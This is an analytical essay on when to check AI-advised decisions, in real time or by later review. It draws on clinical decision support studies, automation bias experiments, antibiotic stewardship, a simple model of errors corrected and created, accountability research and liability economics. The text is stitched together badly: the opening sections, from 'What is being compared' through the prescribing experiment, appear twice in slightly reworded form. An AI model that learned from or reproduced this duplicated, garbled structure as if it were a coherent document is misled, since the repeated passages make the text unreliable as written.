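# Checking AI-Advised Decisions in Real Time or Afterwards: Which Produces Better Decisions?

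## What is being compared

An AI adviser is a system that gives a person a recommendation, a warning or a comment and leaves the decision to that person. Doctors use such systems to choose drugs, and recruiters and benefits offices use them to assess applications. Both the adviser and the person can be wrong, so many organisations add a check and must choose when to do it. A real-time check happens before the decision takes effect, while the person can still change it with no consequence except a delay. Later review is any check after that point, from a second look within days to a yearly audit.

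OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a visit to a primary care clinic in Nairobi where a clinician had recorded acute bacterial tonsillitis as the diagnosis. The patient's blood count also showed low haemoglobin and unusually small red cells, which together point to anaemia. AI Consult, a tool that reads the record in the background while the clinician works, flagged the omission and recommended that the treatment plan cover it. The clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis. Suppose a quality team also compares the file with the national guideline a month later. The team may know by then whether the patient came back, and it will have dozens of similar files for comparison, but its review will come too late to change how this patient was treated after the visit.

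### Two arrangements under one name

"Oversight" can mean a person checking a machine or a machine checking a person. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, uses the first meaning, in which a human operator monitors an automated system, evaluates its decisions and can step in. One of its examples is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, an algorithm that Durham police in England introduced in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the algorithm.

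In Nairobi the order was reversed. The clinician committed to a diagnosis and the software commented on it.

The two arrangements go wrong in different ways. An officer who sees the risk score first may never form an opinion that could conflict with it. The EDPS argues that when someone accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is effectively automated. A clinician who has already written down a plan has her own opinion, but she may abandon a sound plan because of a false alarm or treat the absence of an alert as approval.

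Much laboratory work on AI advice also asks for the human's answer first. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, uses the judge-advisor system, in which a participant makes a prediction and rates her confidence, sees the AI's prediction, and then answers again. The difference between her first and final answers measures how much the advice influenced her. A police force that never records a first answer can't measure this.

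Sources also differ on which period "oversight" covers. The 2025 briefing focuses on the time before an output takes effect, because an operator can still prevent harm then. In the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), oversight covers measures both during and after a system's operation, including audits of past decisions.

### The moments at which someone can check

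The later the check, the more the checker knows and the less anyone can change.

| Moment | What the checker can know | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Advice before the person has a view | The case file and the machine's output | Everything |
| Advice during the work | The part of the record that exists so far | Everything not yet ordered or promised |
| Check on a provisional decision | The full record and the person's own answer | The whole decision, at the price of a delay |
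| Second look within days | New test results and the first effects | The rest of the course of action |
| Periodic audit or review board | Final outcomes and patterns across many cases | Rules, training and future decisions; seldom the case itself |

Checking AI advice has a drawback even at the earliest moment. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested what it calls the one-step workflow, in which radiologists saw the X-ray and the AI's findings at the same time. Nothing has happened to the patient at that point, but the radiologist can no longer find out what she would have thought without the AI.

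Advice given during the work can arrive seconds too late to affect a decision. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants worked through written emergency cases and judged, for example, whether a patient needed a blood transfusion. The display was due to show a correct recommendation for 306 of these decisions, but in 103 of them, about a third, the participant answered and moved on to the next case before it appeared.

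A check on a provisional decision looks like the best of the five, since the checker has the full record and nothing irreversible has happened. But whether a decision is still provisional is partly a social matter, because a plan can become harder to change before any treatment starts. Penda Health, the clinic network that built AI Consult, considered running the tool only when a patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that clinicians had often explained the next steps to the patient by then, and could find it uncomfortable to take them back.

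Hospitals routinely use a form of later review called "prospective audit and feedback". A trained team, often led by an infectious disease physician, reviews current antibiotic orders and gives the prescribers written or spoken recommendations. According to *Antimicrobial Stewardship in the Hospital Setting*, teams usually do this between twice a week and daily. The label causes some confusion, and *Antimicrobial stewardship*, another review of the field, describes the advice as "real-time". But it is later review, because the team gives its advice after the doctor has prescribed, usually when the patient has already had some doses. The advice can still improve much of the treatment.

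In periodic audit and feedback, someone measures a professional's past decisions against a standard and reports the result back. The EDPS checklist suggests sampling a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10%, and including both approvals and refusals. Auditors often know how the decisions turned out, which helps them find harm but also exposes them to outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by its result rather than by what the person knew when making it. A review board may be able to reopen a refused benefit claim, but it cannot reverse the decision to give a patient a drug once the patient has taken it.

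### What "better" can mean

A process measure records whether someone did the right thing, such as prescribing the drug that the guideline recommends, while an outcome measure records what then happened to the person affected. Researchers rely on process measures because every prescription provides data, whereas deaths are rare and have many causes besides the prescription.

The two can come apart. *Antimicrobial Stewardship in the Hospital Setting* cites a meta-analysis of six observational studies, with more than 14,000 intensive care patients, in which review after prescription went with lower antibiotic use and no difference in mortality. Someone who hoped for fewer deaths will read that as a failure. Someone who worries about resistant bacteria will read it as a success, because the hospitals used less of the drugs at no visible cost in lives. (The studies were observational, so something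 other than the reviews may explain part of the fall.)

Speed is a separate question from accuracy. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, mentions an alert that made an order nearly impossible to place and caused clinically important delays to treatment. An alert that stops dangerous orders also delays the sound ones it stops by mistake. A hospital that counts only prescribing errors would rate such an alert highly, but it might switch the alert off if it also counted hours to treatment.

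EDPS counts fairness as part of effective oversight, and average accuracy can hide a lot of unfairness. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring, examines selective adherence, in which people follow a machine's advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. A recruiter who checks one application at a time is unlikely to notice this pattern in her own choices, while an auditor who reviews several hundred of them is much more likely to see it.

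Daily corrections can also affect a clinician's later skill. She may learn from them, or she may stop looking for errors that she expects the software to catch. Her results look good in both cases while the software is running, so an organisation has to remove it for a while to tell which has happened. The EDPS checklist therefore recommends that organisations periodically test how their operators decide without the software.

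### Over-reliance, ignored warnings and blocks

The main worry about real-time advice is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine without enough independent checking. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. It can lead to commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine gave no warning.

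*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) measured how correct and incorrect alerts affect prescribing errors. The researchers gave 120 Australian medical students nine simulated prescribing tasks, each with one harmful order among safe ones. The students used a common form of clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians patient-specific advice or warnings while they work. When the software gave no alerts, and the students knew it wouldn't, they missed the harmful order in 49% of tasks. Correct alerts cut that to 8%. In other tasks, the researchers made the software miss the harmful order and flag a safe one. Students then missed the harmful order 78% of the time, more often than with no alerts, and left out the safe drug 64% of the time because of the false alarm.

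The researchers had warned the students that alerts were occasionally wrong, and the students could open a drug reference with the right answer directly from the prescribing screen. The percentages may not carry over to experienced hospital doctors, but I expect the effect to be in the same direction, because nothing in the set-up made checking difficult.

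## What is being compared

An AI adviser gives a person a recommendation, warning or comment and leaves the decision to them. Doctors use such systems to choose drugs, and recruiters and benefits offices use them to assess applications. Both the adviser and the person can be wrong, so many organisations add a check and must choose when it happens. A real-time check happens before the decision takes effect, while the person can still change it with no consequence except delay. A later review is any check after that point, from a second look within days to a yearly audit.

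One visit to a primary care clinic in Nairobi, described in OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), shows when each kind of check happens. A clinician had recorded acute bacterial tonsillitis as the diagnosis, but the blood count in the same record showed low haemoglobin and unusually small red cells, which together point to anaemia. AI Consult, a tool that reads the record in the background while the clinician works, flagged the omission and recommended that the treatment plan cover anaemia. The clinician then added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis. If a quality team checked the same file against the national guideline a month later, it might know whether the patient had come back, and it would have dozens of similar files to compare it with. By then, though, the patient would either have started treatment for anaemia or have gone a month without it.

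### Two arrangements under one name

"Oversight" can mean that a person checks a machine or that a machine checks a person. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for EU institutions, covers the first arrangement, in which a human operator monitors an automated system, evaluates its decisions and can step in. One of its examples is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, an algorithm that Durham police in England introduced in 2017 to classify suspects as having a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they often followed the algorithm.

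In Nairobi the order was the reverse. The clinician committed to a diagnosis and the software commented on it.

The two arrangements go wrong in different ways. An officer who sees the risk score first may never form an opinion that could conflict with it. EDPS argues that when someone accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. A clinician who has already written down a plan has her own opinion, but she may give up a sound plan because of a false alarm, or take the lack of an alert as confirmation that her plan is right.

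Much laboratory work on AI advice also has people answer before they see the advice. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses the judge-advisor system, in which a participant makes a prediction and rates her confidence, sees the AI's prediction, and then answers again. The gap between her first and final answers shows how far the advice moved her, which a police force cannot measure unless it records a first answer.

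"Oversight" can also refer to checks made at different times. The 2025 briefing focuses on the period before an output takes effect, because an operator can still prevent harm then. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) uses the term for measures both during and after a system's operation, and it lists audits of past decisions.

### The moments at which someone can check

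The later the check, the more the checker knows and the less anyone can change.

| Moment | What the checker can know | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Advice before the person has a view | The case file and the machine's output | Everything |
| Advice during the work | The part of the record that exists so far | Everything not yet ordered or promised |
| Check on a provisional decision | The full record and the person's own answer | The whole decision, at the price of a delay |
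| Second look within days | New test results and the first effects | The rest of the course of action |
| Periodic audit or review board | Final outcomes and patterns across many cases | Rules, training and future decisions; seldom the case itself |

In an experiment reported in *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), radiologists using a one-step workflow saw the X-ray and the AI's findings at the same time. This is the earliest moment to check the AI's advice, and nothing has happened to the patient yet, but the radiologist can no longer find out what she would have thought without the AI.

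Advice given during the work can arrive seconds too late to be used. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants worked through written emergency cases and judged, for example, whether a patient needed a blood transfusion. The display was due to show a correct recommendation for 306 decisions, but in 103 of them, about a third, the participant answered and moved on to the next case before it appeared.

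A check on a provisional decision looks like the best of the five, since the checker has the full record and nothing irreversible has happened. But a decision can become harder to change for social reasons before anyone carries it out. Penda Health, the clinic network that built AI Consult, at first explored running the tool only when a patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians had often explained the next steps to the patient by then, and could find it uncomfortable to take them back.

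Hospitals routinely take a second look at antibiotic prescriptions through "prospective audit and feedback". A trained team, often led by an infectious disease physician, goes through current antibiotic orders and gives the prescribers written or spoken recommendations. *Antimicrobial Stewardship in the Hospital Setting* reports that these reviews usually range from daily to twice a week. *Antimicrobial stewardship*, another review of the field, describes this checking as "real-time", but it is a form of later review because the team steps in after the doctor has prescribed. The patient has usually had some doses by then, though the team can still correct much of the treatment.

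In periodic audit and feedback, someone measures a professional's past decisions against a standard and reports the results to them. The EDPS checklist suggests sampling a fixed share of decision logs, such as 10%, and including both approvals and refusals. Auditors often know how the decisions turned out, which helps them find harm but also exposes them to outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by its result rather than by what the person knew when making it. A review board may be able to reopen a refused benefit claim, but it cannot take back a drug that a patient has already received.

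### What "better" can mean

A process measure records whether someone did the right thing, such as prescribing the drug the guideline recommends. An outcome measure records what then happened to the person affected. Process measures are more practical for researchers because every prescription yields one, whereas deaths are rare and have many causes besides the prescription.

The two can come apart. *Antimicrobial Stewardship in the Hospital Setting* cites a meta-analysis of six observational studies, with more than 14,000 intensive care patients, in which review after prescription went with lower antibiotic use and no difference in mortality. Someone who hoped for fewer deaths will read that as a failure. Someone who worries about resistant bacteria will read it as a success, because the hospitals used less of the drugs at no visible cost in lives. (The studies were observational, so something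 other than the reviews may explain part of the fall.)

Speed is a separate question. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, mentions an alert that almost completely blocked an order and caused clinically important delays to treatment. An alert that blocks dangerous orders also delays any sound orders it stops by mistake. A hospital might rank such an alert highly if it counts only prescribing errors, but switch it off if it also counts hours to treatment.

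EDPS counts fairness as part of effective oversight, and average accuracy can hide considerable unfairness. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring, addresses selective adherence, in which people follow a machine's advice only in some cases, for instance when it fits a stereotype. A recruiter who checks one application at a time has little chance of noticing this pattern in her own choices, while an auditor reviewing several hundred applications has a much better chance.

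Another outcome to compare is later skill. A clinician who gets corrections every day may learn from them, or she may stop looking for errors she expects the software to catch. Her results can look good in both cases while the software is running, so telling them apart requires taking it away for a while. The EDPS checklist includes periodic tests of how operators decide without the software.

### Over-reliance, ignored warnings and blocks

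The main worry about real-time advice is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine without enough independent checking. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. It can lead a person to act on wrong advice (a commission error) or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it (an omission error).

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues tested how correct and faulty alerts affect prescribing errors. They gave 120 Australian medical students nine simulated prescribing tasks, each with one harmful order among safe ones. The alerts were a common form of clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians patient-specific advice or warnings while they work. In tasks without alerts, students missed the harmful order 49% of the time. Correct alerts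 cut that to 8%. In other tasks, the researchers set the software to miss the harmful order and flag a safe one instead. Students then missed the harmful order 78% of the time, more often than with no alerts, and 64% of the time they left out the safe drug because of the false alarm.

The researchers had warned the students that alerts were occasionally wrong, and each alert gave direct access to a drug reference that students could use to find out whether it was right. The students had less experience than ward doctors, so the percentages may differ in a hospital. But inexperience is a poor explanation for why they did worse with the software than without it, since the same students worked both ways.

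Alert fatigue is the opposite failure, a habit of dismissing warnings that develops when many of them are irrelevant or wrong. People usually look for it in overrides, meaning decisions that go against the adviser's recommendation or warning. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites a finding that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. But an override can be right, as when a doctor dismisses a warning about an allergy that the patient does not have.

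Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined alert fatigue in a measurable way, using the number of alerts as a proxy. They propose measuring alert fatigue as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline. By that standard, a high override rate by itself is weak evidence of alert fatigue, because the rate may have been high, and justified, from the first day.

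A hard stop blocks an action until someone approves it or a condition is met. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) counts an alert as a hard stop if the user either cannot proceed at all or needs a third party to override it. A soft stop, as defined in *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, usually requires only an acknowledgement. AI Consult's most urgent warnings are soft stops by this definition, because the clinician must view them but may then proceed without changing anything. Hard stops prevent clinicians from ignoring warnings, but they depend entirely on the underlying rule being right. A clinician who sees that the rule is wrong still has to find someone to override the stop.

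### Why timing is hard to isolate

Few studies come close to a fair test of timing, which would use the same reviewers, the same kinds of cases and the same power to say no, and would place the check before the decision in one group and after it in the other.

Antibiotic prescribing is another example where early and late checks differ in more than timing. Under pre-authorisation, a pharmacist or a specialist must approve certain drugs before the pharmacy releases them, as *State of the Art of Antimicrobial and Diagnostic Stewardship in Pediatric Setting* describes. Under prospective audit and feedback, the doctor prescribes freely and a team comments afterwards. *Guidelines for Antibiotic Prescription in Intensive Care Unit* notes that pre-authorisation affects only restricted drugs and may delay the first dose, while the later review requires a lot of staff and relies on voluntary compliance.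 *Antimicrobial stewardship* puts reported compliance with the optional advice at 70 to 90%. So if a hospital prescribes better under pre-authorisation, the reason may be that the reviewer's answer is binding rather than that it comes early.

Calgary's hospitals stopped requiring prior authorisation for restricted antibiotics in May 2022 because of a new electronic record system and a move to common rules across the province. *Assessing the impact of discontinuation of formulary prior authorization on antibiotic prescribing* compares the 24 months before the change with the 8 months after. The new software arrived at the same time as the change, and the earlier period covers two years of the covid-19 pandemic. Any change in prescribing could therefore have come from the end of prior authorisation, the software or differences in the patients.

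A careful trial could remove some of these differences by assigning the same specialists to both groups, giving them equal caseloads and making their advice optional throughout. Other differences come from the timing itself. A reviewer on the third day may have laboratory results that nobody had on the first, and no reviewer can block an order that a nurse has already carried out. An organisation accepts these differences when it chooses when to check decisions, so a trial that removed them would not compare the options that hospitals have.

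A cleaner comparison is possible within real-time checking. Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in the same 40 X-rays of dogs, using the same AI tool. One group saw the AI's output with the image, while the other had to enter a provisional diagnosis first. The second group agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right, though with only 19 participants the estimate is rough. Both groups saw the AI's output before finalizing their answers, so the experiment tests the effect of making a provisional diagnosis first, but doesn't compare either approach with reviewing decisions afterwards.

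## A simple model of when each kind of check helps

A check made before a decision takes effect can correct a mistake, but it can also lead someone to abandon a decision that was right. Which happens more often depends on the software, the person using it and, more than one might expect, how many mistakes there were to correct.

### Errors corrected and errors created

Take a clinician who has made a provisional decision, and software that may then flag it. Five quantities describe what happens next:

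- e is the share of her provisional decisions that are wrong.
- s is the share of wrong decisions that the software flags.
- f is the share of right decisions that it flags by mistake.
- a is the chance that she heeds a correct flag.
- b is the chance that she heeds a false one.

Assume that heeding a correct flag always puts the decision right, that heeding a false one always spoils it, and that a flag she ignores changes nothing. For any given decision, the chance that she corrects an error is e·s·a, and the chance that she creates one is (1 − e)·f·b. The difference is what the check achieves:

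errors removed per decision = e·s·a − (1 − e)·f·b

Setting this to zero and solving for e gives the break-even error rate. Below it, the check creates more errors than it removes:

break-even e = f·b / (s·a + f·b)

The calculation below is for 1,000 decisions, with s = 0.8, f = 0.1, a = 0.6 and b = 0.1. These values are invented, though field trials have measured rates of heeding. The results are averages, so they include decimals.

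| Per 1,000 decisions | 10% wrong at first | 2% wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the check | 100 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 80 | 16 |
| False flags | 90 | 98 |
| Errors corrected | 48 | 9.6 |
| Errors created | 9 | 9.8 |
| Wrong after the check | 61 | 20.2 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 47% | 14% |

The software performs equally well in both columns, and the clinician responds to it in the same way. The right-hand column has too few mistakes for the benefit of catching them to outweigh the harm from false flags. The break-even error rate is 0.01/0.49, or about 2%, so a check that removes two errors in five in one clinic does slightly more harm than good in another where the error rate is just below that level.

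Few organisations know their true error rate, but we can write the condition without it. The check helps if the share of flags that are correct is higher than b/(a + b). With the numbers above, that threshold is about 14%. A hospital can estimate both the share and the threshold by having an expert judge a batch of flags and recording which ones the clinicians heeded. For someone who follows every flag, a and b are both 1, so more than half the flags have to be correct. Even at an error rate of 10%, where 47% of flags are correct, that person would do slightly better without the software.

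### Over-reliance, fatigue and the number of flags

Automation bias raises b. When the software in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment wrongly flagged a safe drug, students left it out 64% of the time. If we use that as a rough value for b and change nothing else, then at an error rate of 10% the check corrects 48 errors and creates about 58, so the clinician makes 110 wrong decisions instead of 100. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because someone who follows false flags that often will tend to follow correct ones often too. If a also rises, to 0.9, she makes about 86 wrong decisions, which is better than with no check but much worse than 61.

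Omission errors, the other half of automation bias, raise e and are not captured by a or b. In the same experiment, students missed harmful orders about 1.6 times as often when the software failed to flag them as when there were no alerts. If the clinician's first-draft error rate rose in the same proportion, from 10% to about 16%, she would end up with about 92 wrong decisions after the check, and the check would lose nearly all its benefit.

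Alert fatigue lowers a. If the clinician heeds only one correct flag in five, the check corrects 16 errors instead of 48, and the break-even rate rises from 2% to about 6%. But a fatigued clinician may also dismiss more false flags, which lowers b. If a and b both fall to a third of their old values, the break-even rate stays the same and the check removes a net 13 errors instead of 39. So fatigue can make a check nearly useless without making it harmful. The check becomes harmful when clinicians keep obeying false flags but ignore correct ones, which might happen if the false flags are easier to act on.

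Designers can't choose s and f separately. Tetlock and Mellers explain why in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, using signal detection theory, which distinguishes how well someone can tell two things apart from how much evidence they need before raising an alarm. Equally skilled intelligence analysts judging which countries are developing nuclear weapons can make different mistakes, because one accepts many false alarms to avoid a single miss and another does the opposite. Pressure from superiors may only move an analyst from one kind of mistake to the other.

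The same is true of alert software. In each row of the next table, the software is about equally good at telling wrong decisions from right ones, and only its threshold differs. The clinician's a and b stay at 0.6 and 0.1.

| Setting | Wrong after the check, from 100 | Wrong after the check, from 20 | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few flags (s = 0.6, f = 0.03) | 67 | 16 | 0.8% |
| Medium (s = 0.8, f = 0.1) | 61 | 20 | 2% |
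| Many flags (s = 0.95, f = 0.3) | 70 | 38 | 5% |

Where mistakes are rare, the sparing setting turns a useless check into a helpful one. The most sensitive setting catches 95% of errors but is the worst of the three in both clinics. The table also overstates how well it would perform, because a clinician is unlikely to keep reading its flags as carefully as those from the sparing setting. At an error rate of 10%, it produces 365 flags per 1,000 decisions, only a quarter of them correct, while the sparing setting produces 87.

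### Adding later review

Later review needs different quantities. Let r be the share of past decisions that a reviewer samples, d the chance that she detects a wrong one, and u the chance that someone can still undo the harm. Then

errors undone per decision = e·r·d·u

Suppose again that 10% of 1,000 decisions are wrong. Suppose also that the reviewer samples 100 of the decisions, that she detects 80% of the errors in her sample, and that half of the errors she detects can be reversed. These numbers are also invented. Her sample contains about 10 wrong decisions, of which she detects 8 and the clinic undoes 4.

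That is far fewer than the 39 errors that the real-time check removed, mostly because she reads only a sample of the files. If she read all 1,000, the clinic would undo 40 errors. Even this comparison slightly favors reviewing afterwards, because the formula for later review leaves out sound decisions that the reviewer wrongly condemns and findings that the clinician rejects. A fuller version would include the reviewer's false flags and the rates at which the clinician accepts her findings.

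Later review probably helps most by improving future decisions. If feedback from the sample cuts the clinician's error rate from 10% to 8%, it prevents 20 errors in every 1,000 later decisions for as long as the improvement lasts, five times as many as the clinic undid directly. To match the real-time check, feedback and sampling together would have to bring the error rate down to about 6.4%, which is a large improvement to expect from a monthly report.

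The fall also has to be real. Tetlock and Mellers describe how division managers at H. J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers produced steady growth by shifting the timing of shipments and paying for services before receiving them, which hurt the company as a whole. A clinician who knows which entries an auditor counts can likewise improve her score just by filling them in.

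The gain from using both methods is smaller than the sum of their separate gains. When feedback holds the error rate at 8%, the real-time check removes 29 errors per 1,000 decisions, instead of 39 without feedback, and leaves 51. If feedback lowered the rate below 2%, the check would start to do harm, even with the same software and staff. An organisation that trains its people well should therefore expect to raise the threshold for its alerts or switch some of them off.

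The comparison changes when mistakes are already rare. At an error rate of 2%, the real-time check in the example adds 0.2 errors per 1,000 decisions. Reviewing a 10% sample afterwards undoes 0.8 errors, and feedback that cuts errors by a fifth prevents another 4.

### Delay, and facts that arrive later

So far the model has ignored the downsides of pausing. At an error rate of 10%, the software interrupts the clinician 170 times to remove 39 errors, or a little over four interruptions per error. If each interruption takes a minute, most people would consider that well worth it. At 3%, just above break-even, it takes about 26 interruptions to remove one error. If every decision has to wait for approval, as under pre-authorisation of restricted antibiotics, it also takes about 26 delays to remove one error, even at a 10% error rate. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a delay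 does. An hour's wait matters little for a routine prescription but may matter a great deal for a patient with sepsis.

Waiting can also make the check better, because some information isn't available yet when the clinician decides. Suppose a specialist could check an antibiotic prescription on the day it is written or three days later, when the laboratory has identified the bacterium. On the first day, she would catch half of the wrong prescriptions and query 10% of the right ones. With the laboratory result, she would catch 90% of the wrong ones and query 2% of the right ones. In this example, a is still 0.6, b is still 0.1, and she checks every case.

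Checking on the day of the decision then removes 21 errors per 1,000 decisions. Checking on the third day corrects 54 prescriptions and spoils about 2, but by then some patients have already been harmed. The later check does more good if its corrections still come in time to spare at least 42% of those 54 patients the harm. If they spare only a third, the early check is better, even though it is much less accurate.

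A specialist could combine the two checks by using the early one to stop prescriptions that would do harm within three days, and reviewing the rest after the laboratory reports.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula counts every error equally. If failing to correct a mistake is ten times as bad as spoiling a good decision, the break-even rate in the first example falls from 2% to 0.2%, and many false flags become tolerable. That weighting may well be right for an alert about a fatal drug interaction, but not for one about a missing entry in a form.

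Averages also hide differences between cases. With an overall error rate of 10%, half the decisions could be hard, with a 19% error rate, and the other half easy, with a 1% error rate. The check would then help only with the hard decisions. Switching it off for the easy ones would raise the number of errors removed from 39 to about 42 and eliminate almost a third of the flags. Averages can also hide the fact that a check helps one group of patients or applicants and harms another.

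The model omits the effect of years of software use on a clinician's skill, as well as disagreement about which decisions are wrong. Its biggest simplification is that it treats its numbers as fixed. People who know that someone will review their work may decide differently from the start, and people may respond differently to criticism if they have just committed to a decision. The timing of a check could then change e and a directly, which is a matter for psychology.

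### Expecting to justify a decision

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed a large literature and found that making people answer for their judgements can reduce bias, have no effect or make bias worse. Tetlock told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. The kind that helps is what he calls "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience". People need to expect, before they decide, that they will answer to someone they respect whose views they don't know, and they need to be free of pressure to defend something they have already said or done.

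The clearest demonstration is *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989), which asked 325 people about four disputed policies, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants believed their answers were anonymous. Others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Some of this second group heard that the other person was liberal, some heard that the person was conservative, and the rest heard nothing about the person's views. Half of all participants wrote down their thoughts before marking their position on a scale, and the other half wrote them down afterwards.

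Coders then scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity. Someone who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric got a 1. Someone who felt torn between the horror of some crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person got a 3.

| Expected audience | Thoughts written before committing | Thoughts written after committing |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
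| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People thought in more complex ways when they wrote down their thoughts before committing to a position and didn't know what their audience believed. Among people who had already committed, those who expected to justify their views wrote simpler and more one-sided thoughts than those who didn't. Commitment alone didn't have this effect, since anonymous participants scored about the same whether they wrote before or after committing. People who knew their audience's politics and wrote before committing shifted their stated opinions towards that audience.

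These differences are modest and near the bottom of the scale, and complex thoughts aren't necessarily accurate. Tetlock and colleagues also didn't test what happens when a review comes as a surprise, since everyone who had to justify an opinion knew they would have to before taking a position.

That detail favours later review more than the usual summary of this research does. A clinician who knows that a colleague will read a tenth of her files is accountable before she decides, even though the reading happens a month later. That expectation could lower e across all her decisions, including the 90% that nobody reads. She is likely to defend herself when they discuss a particular file, which may reduce what she learns.

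A real-time comment on a provisional decision falls between the two. The clinician can still change her mind, but she has taken a position, and if she has already explained it to the patient, she has more to defend. That would lower a. Showing her the recommendation before she decides avoids this, but if she knows that her supervisor trusts the software, she can tell which answer the supervisor would prefer. Experiments with automated aids test whether these effects, found with political opinions, also occur with advice from a machine.

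### Prior control and later liability

Economists have studied a similar choice in the law of accidents. A government can make restaurants meet a fire code before any fire happens, or it can let victims sue after one. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares the two approaches on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each approach costs to administer.

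Shavell (1983) models the trade-off in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. A firm spends x on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The socially optimal x minimises x + p(x)·h. But a firm that faces a lawsuit with probability q and has assets of y will minimise x + p(x)·q·min(h, y). It spends too little on care whenever it might escape a suit or couldn't pay the full damages.

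Regulation avoids that problem, but the regulator can't see how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard to suit the average. Safe firms then spend too much on care and dangerous ones too little. Regulation does better than liability when firms are similar or often escape liability, and worse when they differ widely and seldom escape it.

In the example of later review, reviewers sample 10% of decisions and detect 80% of the errors in that sample, so a wrong decision has only an 8% chance of being found. This probability corresponds to q in the model. An alert that applies one rule to every patient resembles the uniform standard. An AI adviser that reads the individual record should suffer less from that standard's weakness, though it still can't use what the clinician has seen but not written down.

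The analogy is limited. Shavell's firms weigh the cost of taking care against the penalty they face if caught, but many clinical errors are slips or result from gaps in knowledge, and a penalty can't supply a fact the clinician doesn't know.

Later checks can cost less. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, imagines restaurants where a $2,000 sprinkler system cuts the risk of a fire from 4% to 1%, and a fire does $100,000 of harm. An inspector who checks every restaurant for sprinklers spends $500 on each. A court checks only after a fire, also at a cost of $500. Restaurants still install the sprinklers, because going without them means an expected bill of $4,000 (4% of $100,000). The risk of a fire is therefore 1%, and the court's expected cost is $5 per restaurant. The example assumes that courts make no mistakes and that restaurants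 can pay for the harm.

Reviewers can borrow the idea by checking only the decisions that were followed by visible harm. Suppose that visible harm follows 10% of wrong decisions and 1% of right ones. If 100 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, reviewers would check 19 files, 10 of which contain errors. A random sample would need 100 files to include as many errors. But the harm has already happened in those 19 cases, knowing about it can cause outcome bias, and the reviewer never sees the 90 wrong decisions that did no visible harm.

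In Shavell's 1983 model, combining a prior standard with liability is generally best, unless the threat of liability is complete or very weak. The standard can then be lower than it would be alone, because liability gives the riskier firms a reason to exceed it. For AI advice, that would mean keeping real-time alerts for serious and likely errors and leaving the finer points to later review. Shavell's 2012 paper also argues that meeting a regulation shouldn't protect a firm from a negligence claim, since a court can examine more than an inspector can. By the same reasoning, the audit sample should still include decisions that the real-time check did not flag.

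## Studies that compare early and late checks directly

Most studies that compare early and late checks directly are about antibiotics in hospitals. A doctor who suspects a serious infection usually has to choose a drug before the laboratory identifies the bacterium, so she often picks one that works against many kinds. Culture results, which show what is growing in the patient's blood or urine and which drugs kill it, arrive over the next two or three days. She can then switch to a narrower drug or stop treatment. If she does neither, the patient may take a broad antibiotic for a week without needing it, which gives bacteria more chance to become resistant. Anderson, Watson and colleagues (2019), in *Feasibility of Core Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions in Community Hospitals*, estimate that 30% to 50% of all antibiotic use is inappropriate.

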